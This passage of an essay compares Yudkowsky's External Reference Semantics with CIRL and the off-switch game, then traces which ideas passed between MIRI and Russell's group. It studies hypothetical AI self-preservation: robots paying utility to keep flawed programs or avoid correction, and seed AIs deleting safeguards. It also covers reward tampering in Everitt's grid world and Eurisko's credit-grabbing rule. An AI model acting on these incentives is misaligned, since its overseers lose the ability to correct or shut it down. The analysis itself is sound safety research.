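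ERS has some protection that CIRL lacks. Its AI expects to find parts of Friendliness that nobody has listed, so a programmer's horror could make it suspect that it has missed something. A CIRL robot with a fixed Θ would have to explain her horror with the hypotheses it already has. But the ERS AI might look for the missing part in libraries or brain scans and still refuse to be switched off.

Arbital's article suggests that a real solution would need an AI that believes its own reasoning about its goal will come out wrong, even after it has taken that belief into account. It compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the one where you die. Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions of 2001 come close to this, because they would have the AI distrust certain conclusions just because it has reached them. But Yudkowsky adds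 that an injunction will last only while the AI is more likely to be wrong than right when it reaches such a conclusion, so an AI that became a better judge than its programmers would outgrow it.

Both designs therefore rely on what their makers put in at the start. In CIRL, Θ has to include what H wants, the formula that turns θ into reward has to be correct, and R needs a sound model of how H chooses. ERS needs less detail about the goal but more philosophy, because the AI has to begin with the right idea of what its programmers' words are evidence about and enough moral judgement to tell a good reason from a rationalization. There also has to be something for moral reasoning to converge on. An AI with a mistaken idea of rationalization could dismiss every objection to its plans as a rationalization, and further argument from the programmers would only confirm its view.

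Yudkowsky's published statements changed in emphasis. In 2001 he presented an AI's growing independence as something to design for, and in 2022 he argued that an AI which learns its goal from people will stop letting them correct it. Neither Arbital's article nor his published replies to Russell mention ERS or say that he had given it up. The two positions are compatible, because the independent AI of 2001 closely resembles the Sovereign of 2022. He probably lost confidence that an imperfect starting point would converge on the right values. Arbital's article gives some support for this by saying that coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 account of what the AI should aim at, doesn't look like something anyone could write down as a simple function of what an AI observes.

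## Machines that can change themselves

A seed AI can rewrite anything its makers put into it, including its prior, its rules for weighing evidence and the code that makes it accept corrections. It can remove any safeguard it sees no use for. Yudkowsky concluded that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and that force would be useless against such a machine.

### Why a safeguard needs a reason

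Suppose programmers write code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore contrary evidence. A young AI will believe it, but an older AI that can examine its own beliefs will notice that no observation supports this one and correct the code. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that writing a craving for ice cream into the source code would work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream". If the AI would not accept the remark as a good reason to eat ice cream, it has no reason to keep the code either.

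A useful feature survives much better. If somebody replaces the AI's sorting algorithm with a slower one and erases its memory of the original, the AI will eventually reinvent the faster one, because one of its goals is to think efficiently. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards to work the same way. Programmers could add a safeguard before the AI understood the reason for it, but the reason had to be real, and the AI had to be able to understand it by the time it began to question the safeguard. He warned against relying on prohibitions, because each would need another prohibition to protect it and every increase in the AI's intelligence would become a threat.

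The AI could rewrite its goals too, but it would judge a new goal as it judges any other action, by whether it leads to Friendliness. A Friendly AI would not add unFriendly goals, because they would probably lead to unFriendly events. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof along these lines for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The 2016 proof by Everitt and colleagues about realistic agents does not need that condition, so a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

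### The rule that took credit

Yudkowsky traced the problem of self-modification back to Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and could change its own code. Lenat reported in 1983 that one of its first rules quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture. Eurisko's rules could also alter any safeguard he added, so he eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

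Yudkowsky expected this to work for a young AI, but a mature one would need to improve its goal system. He proposed that the programmers replace the barrier by telling the AI that changes to its goal system are likely to be disastrous. The AI would then make no changes while it could not predict their results. As its predictions improved, it could allow the changes it understood.

An AI with enough foresight would also see what was wrong with Eurisko's trick. Suppose it believes that a subgoal has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal. Changing the stored figure to 100 per cent would make the AI spend more effort on the subgoal without making the subgoal any more useful. In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal cannot raise its own priority this way, because the AI judges every action by its predicted effect on the supergoals and would see that changing the figure wastes effort.

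### A stray letter

ERS lets an AI conclude that its description of Friendliness is wrong, but the AI also needs a way to recognize a bug in the code that weighs the evidence, or a flaw in the idea of ERS itself. Yudkowsky meant causal validity semantics to provide one.

He illustrates this with an AI typing the word "friendly". After the first two letters, something unexpected inserts a "q". Unless the AI has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q" and carries on. The "q" is an extraneous cause, something that came between a plan and its result.

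With causal validity semantics, the AI views its own code in the same way. Its programmers wrote the code to carry out a plan, but a typo, a bug or a bad design may have kept it from doing what they intended. The AI therefore treats each line of code as evidence that a programmer thought the line was a good idea. If the line does not achieve what the programmers were trying to achieve, the AI should rewrite itself as they should have written it.

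Yudkowsky suggests teaching this in small steps. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that she hit the wrong key. The AI learns that what she types can differ from what she means. Later lessons cover decisions she based on false beliefs, and then errors in her moral reasoning.

He also wanted the AI to follow a rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. The rule is meant for a philosophical crisis in which the AI suspects that its programmers were wrong about everything. Without the rule, the AI might decide that human morality is worthless and look for a purpose of its own. But its judgement came from humans, so if theirs is worthless, so is its judgement about what to do instead. The rule also protects against accidents. If radiation flips a bit and creates a new goal, the AI has no reason to think that radiation is a valid source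 of goals.

This rule would make nothing valid, because the causes of human morality go back to chemicals and stars, which have no purposes. Yudkowsky responded that if the rule abolished all values, there would be no reason left to follow it, though he admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this part. The AI has to judge each of its principles by the others. He accepted that this is circular but thought that an AI with a rich enough network of principles would notice an arbitrary addition and reject it. If the AI lost the entire network, nothing would restore it, and he hoped the AI would then shut down in an orderly way.

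### Before it is too late to add

Yudkowsky wanted causal validity semantics in place before the AI could conceive of a philosophical crisis. Programmers cannot add it at the beginning, because the AI must first know that it has source code and that people wrote it. He recommended adding each layer one stage before the AI needed it, while programmers could still change the AI from outside.

With only ERS, a programmer eventually loses the ability to change the AI's design by talking to it. Her remarks affect the AI only as evidence, and a superintelligence that can predict everything she will say learns almost nothing when she says it. ERS also uses her remarks to update the AI's beliefs about its goal, but has no explicit way to turn them into design changes. If the design is wrong, she may be unable to say anything that would fix it. An AI with causal validity semantics would make the change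 once it predicted that she would request it for good reasons.

A year later, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote a sample conversation in a mailing list post, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, to show what the design should make possible. A programmer tells an AI named Aileen that if its programmers are horrified, they have probably built it wrongly. There are exceptions, since selfish programmers might be horrified that the AI won't make them kings of the world, but those programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent.

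Aileen points out that this may not help. If its foundations were wrong, they would lead it to believe it was right, and it would override the rule. The programmer suggests that it always leave some chance that any statement is false. Aileen replies that this makes it less certain in general but gives it little reason to side with the programmers. The programmer then argues that obeying mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, while refusing correct ones is not. Aileen accepts this and also concludes that if the programmers begin to contradict what they taught it about recognizing mistakes, just to get its agreement, they are probably the ones who are wrong.

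Aileen behaves as Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to behave, rejecting a safeguard it cannot justify and adopting one it can. But he wrote both sides of the conversation. He also warned that anyone who really had this conversation with an AI would be far behind on their work, because an AI able to talk like this should already have learned such things.

### What a CIRL robot cannot do

A CIRL robot cannot delete its safeguards, because no action in the game affects its program. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, R's actions change only the state of the world. R's belief about θ changes as it watches H, but the prior, the set Θ, the reward formula and R's way of choosing actions are all outside the state. In the office-supplies game, the state does not include R's code, so R has no action that would make it stop learning from H.

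The definition also rules out one kind of wireheading. R bases its choices only on states and actions and receives no reward signal, so it has nothing like Eurisko's scores to inflate.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare this with other designs in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

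| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It maximizes its present reward function and foresees how changing it would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It maximizes its present reward function and plans as though the function will never change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
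| It treats the user's correction as evidence of what she wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The last design is "direct learning", which includes CIRL in Everitt and colleagues' classification. By definition, a direct learner cannot tamper with its reward function, because it tries to maximize the one the user intended. It can still influence the evidence about that function, but Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, it would do so only to make the evidence more informative. Even this could be unpleasant, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force.

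One assumption is that the evidence has no effect on the world other than informing R. This fails in the office-supplies game, where the staples H makes are evidence about θ but she also gets to keep them. R could therefore have a reason to influence what she makes for the sake of the items themselves.

Another weakness is that R never observes θ or the reward, so it cannot learn from experience how H's actions relate to them, and the designer has to supply the likelihoods. The usual Boltzmann formula describes a person making her own choices and does not cover evidence R has corrupted. If R jogged H's arm and she made a paperclip by accident, R might conclude that she wanted one. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to know when it has caused its own evidence, but it too needs a correct causal model to do so.

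Everitt and colleagues discuss another design that avoids specifying these likelihoods. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximizes that function. This resembles asking what the programmers would have written if nothing had gone wrong, but it applies only to the reward function and treats the rest of the program as given.

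An agent might also tamper with its own learning process. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent to maximize the predicted output of its current learning process, so that it gains nothing by installing a more convenient one.

### Putting the code into the state

A real robot's program is part of the world, so the robot's actions might change it. If the designers add R's code to the state, they must also decide how R predicts its own behaviour after a rewrite. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues found that agents designed as though their actions could not affect them are typically "ignorant", meaning that they assume they will go on choosing as they do now, whatever happens to their code. Such an agent is indifferent to changes in its code and may damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover would if it drove into a rock and broke its computer. A CIRL robot would be ignorant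 in the same way if its designers deployed it without changing the model.

If R does foresee the effects of a rewrite, it has a reason to keep its ability to learn. In the office-supplies game, R would give up 16.7 to see H's choice, and it would give up the same amount to keep the code that learns from her. Once H has made her choice, though, R has nothing more to learn and would delete this code for any small advantage, such as a faster calculation.

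R would also resist having its mistakes corrected. Suppose the programmers realize that H might want rubber bands, and they offer R a new program that can learn this. R predicts that, whatever θ is, the new program has a one in ten chance of deciding that she wants rubber bands and making nothing else. Every θ in R's present Θ gives rubber bands a value of zero, so R expects only 60 from the new program, compared with 66.7 from the old one. R would give up as much as 6.7 to keep the old program, even if H does want rubber bands.

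### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) works out when an agent has a reason to interfere with how it learns its values. In his main example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

If the agent judges its later actions by its present values, each cake or death is worth 0.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judges each outcome by what it will have learned by then, asking is worth 2, because it will do whichever is right, and one cake is then worth 1 and three deaths are worth 3.

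That doesn't help if the agent is sure the answer will be "cake" but stays undecided until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5. Armstrong's solution is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent that knows what it will come to value should value it already.

The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent can make three of the easier option or one of the harder one, and will learn whether cake or death is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier option, for an expected value of 1.5. A reliable source is about to say that the harder option is the right one. Hearing this would leave the agent with equal probabilities for cake and death, but it would then make only one thing, for an expected value of 1, so it would rather not listen. If it already knows what the source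 will say, it should already believe it, and then it has no reason to avoid hearing it.

A CIRL robot that updates correctly meets Armstrong's condition for θ. But the condition governs how the agent's values respond to evidence, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept a better prior or a repair to its updating code.

Armstrong also describes an agent that can accept such changes without being uncertain. When its programmers replace its goal, they add compensation for what it expects to lose. Suppose it expects to score 10 on its old goal if nothing changes, and 4 on its new goal if the goal is replaced. After the change, its utility is its score on the new goal, minus 4, plus 10. It expects a utility of 10 either way, so it neither resists the change nor tries to bring it about. A robot built this way could accept a goal that involved rubber bands even if it had never considered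 them.

Under indifference, Armstrong notes, an agent that can rewrite itself might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and it could build other agents without that machinery. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to discard this kind of feature. The agent would also sacrifice anything its future goals might require for a tiny gain toward its present goal.

### A sign error that the robot could find

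CIRL can express part of causal validity semantics. Carey's faulty robot values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0. If θ is 1, a sign error makes it value the action at 54 instead of −50. The robot therefore always prefers the risky action to the safe one.

Now suppose the robot treats its reward formula as evidence of what the programmers intended and gives it a 10 per cent chance of containing this sign error. It also expects H to give the wrong order 5 per cent of the time. Before she says anything, it values the risky action at about 23. She then orders the safe action. If the formula were right, she would do this only by mistake, so the probability of a sign error rises to about 53 per cent. The robot's estimate for the risky action falls to about −12, and it obeys her.

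An experimenter could test this robot by planting errors in its reward formula and comparing it with a robot that always treats the formula as correct. *Inverse Reward Design* already applies the same idea to one part of a program, the reward function a designer writes.

The two designs therefore differ mainly in scope. CIRL leaves R's program out of the game, but designers could add the program, the ability to foresee the effects of rewriting it, and a list of likely bugs. However, each addition needs a rule for weighing the new evidence, and that rule is also code. The robot in the example cannot find a mistake in the calculation that produced the 53 per cent unless its designers gave it another rule for doing so.

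The two approaches differ in principle over where this process ends. A CIRL model always has some fixed part that the robot cannot question. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with no such part, whose programmers could even tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics. But he described this as an aim and gave no procedure that someone could program. The AI was meant to become the version of itself that a "normative" human would have created, and it would have to work out much of what that meant for itself.

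In his 2002 post, Yudkowsky proposed putting a copy of the AI on secure hardware, stressing it until it failed, and then teaching the original what would have prevented the failure. Programmers might have to switch off nine-tenths of what the AI knew about Friendliness before it failed. Such tests could show that a particular AI was unsafe, but they would provide weaker evidence about the theory, because the programmers could always blame a failure on something they had not yet taught it.

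Yudkowsky tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable" because he thought anything he could imagine going wrong should also look wrong to the AI. To test that claim, an experimenter would need to know which errors the AI should find and what the corrected program should look like. Both are easy to specify for a sign error planted in the code, but programmers who have misunderstood morality itself cannot write down the correct program to compare with the AI's version.

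## Was the later work influenced by the earlier?

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues might have got some of their ideas from Yudkowsky. Good evidence of this would be a citation, an acknowledgement, a distinctive term that both texts use, or personal contact before 2016. The best evidence against it would be a separate line of earlier technical work that could have led to CIRL without ERS.

The CIRL researchers might have learned from Yudkowsky's circle that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, and then either found their own solution or borrowed the circle's solution too. There is much better evidence that they borrowed the problem than that they borrowed the solution.

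### The reference list

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 26 works in the CIRL paper, none of them written by Yudkowsky or published by his institute. They acknowledge funders, including the Future of Life Institute, but no individuals. The words "Friendly", "supergoal" and "corrigible" do not appear in the paper. The closest match in wording comes a year later, when *Inverse Reward Design* contrasts an observation about the goal with a definition of it, but anyone might choose such ordinary words.

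The works they do cite account for nearly every part of the game. Russell proposed learning rewards from behaviour in 1998, three years before *Creating Friendly AI*, and he and Ng published methods for it in 2000. Ramachandran and Amir added a prior over rewards and Bayesian updating in 2007. Fern and colleagues had already modelled an assistant that helps a person with a hidden goal. The reduction to a POMDP comes from research on decentralized control. Earlier work also covered acting so as to be understood, including a 2013 paper by Dragan, one of the four CIRL researchers, on robot movements that reveal the robot's intention. The formal definition calls the human H a "principal" and the robot R an "agent", which are terms from the economics of employers and employees.

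Wiener described the problem itself in 1960, when he warned about giving a machine the wrong purpose and about machines that people cannot interfere with. Someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky could therefore have developed CIRL from these works.

The missing citation is weaker evidence than this ancestry. Hadfield-Menell told Filan, another of Russell's students, in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that part of the motivation for the CIRL paper, the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". He also recalled that AI researchers at the time knew little about existential risk and that the subject was something of a taboo. A self-published document about superintelligence would have been awkward to cite.

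The omission is only weak evidence of independence. Suppose researchers who had borrowed from such a document would leave it out 70 per cent of the time, while researchers who had never seen it would always leave it out. The likelihood ratio in favour of independence is then 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4. By Bayes' rule, this would raise an even chance of independence to only 59 per cent.

### Bostrom's book and the papers on value learning

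One of the 26 works, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), does describe ERS. In discussing value learning, in which an AI has to find out what its goal is, Bostrom explains external reference semantics, programmer affirmations and causal validity semantics by name and credits them to Yudkowsky. Anyone who read that discussion would have met the main idea of ERS two years before the CIRL paper.

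This is the closest published link between the two designs, but it doesn't show that anyone used the passage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the book only to support the claim that solving value alignment matters for the long-term future of AI and humanity. By 2014, Russell had also been working on learning rewards for 16 years.

The earlier work may also have influenced the later through Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objects that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximize their expected rewards, which is not what people want from them. He defines "value learners", which can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function as long as their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. ERS and CIRL both fit this description, but it doesn't require a human, because it leaves the choice of evidence open.

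Dewey's eight references include Russell and Norvig's textbook and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, but not *Creating Friendly AI*. Readers of Bostrom's book nevertheless tended to start with Dewey. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group, recommends his paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety. In his paper about cake and death, Armstrong also credits the idea of agents that learn their values to Dewey and to a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt.

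Nate Soares worked at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His paper *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) cites a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky for the claim that human values are complex and fragile. It also quotes Russell, who had pointed out that a system which optimizes only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extremes. Ideas were therefore moving in both directions by this time.

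Soares first considers a system that learns from examples of good and bad outcomes. If it gives high ratings to cheap mechanical dolls that look like happy people, and predicts that more examples would lower those ratings, it might remove its own ability to learn, for the same reason that an AI with adjustable weights in place of real probabilities might. He also suggests marking off part of the system's model of the world as a "model of the operator" and extracting the operator's preferences from it, which is closer to what a CIRL robot does.

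Yudkowsky designed ERS to remove the incentive to stop learning, but Soares writes that no complete proposal for removing it exists. Soares evidently did not count ERS as one, although his own institute had published it fourteen years earlier. A researcher who followed MIRI's work in 2015 would have been more likely to learn about the problem than about Yudkowsky's original answer to it.

### What Russell knew

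Russell had written about Yudkowsky well before 2016. The 2009 third edition of his textbook with Norvig discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in a passage that Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes in full. Russell and Norvig say Yudkowsky argues that designers should build in friendliness from the start but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will change over time. They describe this as a problem of mechanism design, which calls for checks and balances and for utility functions that stay friendly as the machine changes. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* drew attention to the discussion and noted that 1,200 universities used the book.

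The passage shows that Russell knew of the problem and knew that Yudkowsky expected designers to make mistakes. But it does not mention a machine that is uncertain about its goal. A utility function that stays friendly would still have to be right in the first place, whereas ERS was meant for designers who had got it wrong.

By 2015 the connection was closer. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out a research agenda that first appeared in *AI Magazine* the year before. One paragraph cites Soares on the difficulty of aligning a powerful machine's values with people's, suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a possible approach, and refers readers to Bostrom for ways of specifying goals indirectly. The paper took its statement of the problem partly from MIRI and the suggested approach from Russell's earlier work.

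They also discuss machines that resist being switched off. They credit Steve Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument that such resistance is a natural subgoal, and attribute the term "corrigible" to a 2015 paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. So before the CIRL paper came out, Russell had worked with Daniel Dewey, who wrote *Learning What to Value*, and had put his name to an article citing Yudkowsky. The citations don't prove that Russell had read every cited work, because two other people made major contributions to the first draft.

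AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's short argument that a machine's utility function may not match human values, which are "very difficult to pin down", and that any sufficiently capable system will try to continue existing and to acquire resources. Commenters in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether Russell had reached such conclusions by himself. One argued that MIRI deserved credit either way for reaching them first, when the idea was not yet respectable. Another pointed to the textbook. Their disagreement was about who had recognized the danger, not who had designed a machine to avoid it.

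### A talk in Berkeley

Russell's group and MIRI were both in Berkeley, and they certainly met in 2016. From 27 May to 17 June, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held talks and workshops at MIRI's offices. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, Russell and Fern spoke on the first day, and Hadfield-Menell spoke on 8 June. The programme for that week also listed Soares's value learning problem as a topic.

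This came too late to have led to CIRL. The preprint dates from the same month, and Hadfield-Menell already cites it in his slides, along with one of its results. He may have added the citation before the slides went online, but the researchers could hardly have worked out the theorems and run the experiments in a few days. The two groups may have talked earlier without leaving a written record. In slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) lists MIRI among the organizations working in the same direction as his own centre. This confirms that they were on good terms by then, but not what they had discussed before.

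The talk gives more detail on the origins of the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell took his definition of corrigibility from the 2015 paper that Yudkowsky helped write. By that definition, an agent must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not deceive its programmers, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' control even when it modifies itself. One proposal in the paper was to make the agent indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell objected that an indifferent agent would have no incentive to keep its off switch working, and he offered a CIRL game as an alternative.

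He later confirmed this connection in the interview with Filan, saying that the corrigibility paper had inspired the off-switch game and that he and his colleagues wanted to translate some of the paper's ideas into an assistance game. They were also motivated by Russell's conversations with other AI researchers about existential risk. These researchers often brought up the possibility of simply turning a machine off, and Russell found that they did not recognize the machine's incentive to prevent this.

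Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that the agent in the corrigibility paper, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, has no human to learn from and cannot find out anything more about its utility function, so indifference is the only way to make it accept oversight.

*The Off-Switch Game* therefore takes its problem from a 2015 paper by Yudkowsky and his co-authors, and solves it by making the robot uncertain about its goal. Yudkowsky had proposed this kind of uncertainty in 2001, but the 2015 paper does not use it, so the off-switch researchers can't have learned it there. They already had the idea from CIRL. *The Off-Switch Game* also cites two sources from the CIRL paper's reference list, Fern's model of assistance and Robert Gibbons's work on incentives in organizations.

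### Hibbard's claim

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, has noticed a similar likeness between Russell's work and his own. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), written for general readers, presents his approach as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, argues that his 2012 paper corresponds closely to all three.

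Hibbard's agent learns a model of the world that includes a utility function for each person, and it maximizes the sum of their utilities. It finds those utilities by having its models of people rate interactive pictures of possible futures. It then adjusts the ratings so that helping a dissatisfied person counts for more than helping a contented one.

The two proposals are least alike in how they handle uncertainty. Hibbard divides the work between two agents. The first learns without acting, and the second starts to act only once it has models of everyone's preferences, though it keeps revising them. A CIRL robot may have to act while it still knows very little about θ. Hibbard's agent also questions models of people instead of the people themselves, so they have no opportunity to teach it.

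Russell and Hibbard had been in contact as well. Russell and colleagues cite the 2012 paper in their research agenda and thank Hibbard for his feedback. Hibbard also had links to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which gave the paper a prize and is listed among his affiliations on the title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014). Still, Hibbard does not accuse Russell of borrowing. He regards their agreement as "a form of vindication" and admits that he should have cited the research on inverse reinforcement learning. If he is right, two people in this small field could know of each other's work and still reach similar ideas by different routes.

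### What could have passed from one to the other

Yudkowsky, Russell and Hadfield-Menell do not seem to have published any comment on the similarity between ERS and CIRL. All three have said a great deal in interviews and online discussions, so a remark could easily have been missed. Early drafts, letters or a direct answer from any of the CIRL researchers might settle whether ERS influenced CIRL.

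Without such evidence, one can reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky and his institute influenced how Russell's group thought about shutdown, and that they may also have made the group more interested in value alignment generally. Their effect on that wider interest would be hard to separate from Wiener's, or from that of Russell's own experience with badly chosen rewards.

Any influence on the mathematics of CIRL is much less likely. Russell or one of his colleagues may have read Bostrom's account of ERS and remembered it. But they would have learned from it to treat the goal as unknown and human statements as evidence, and research on inverse reinforcement learning had already brought them close to doing that. ERS does not treat the human as a second player with her own reason to teach, so that idea would be their own contribution even if they had known *Creating Friendly AI* well.
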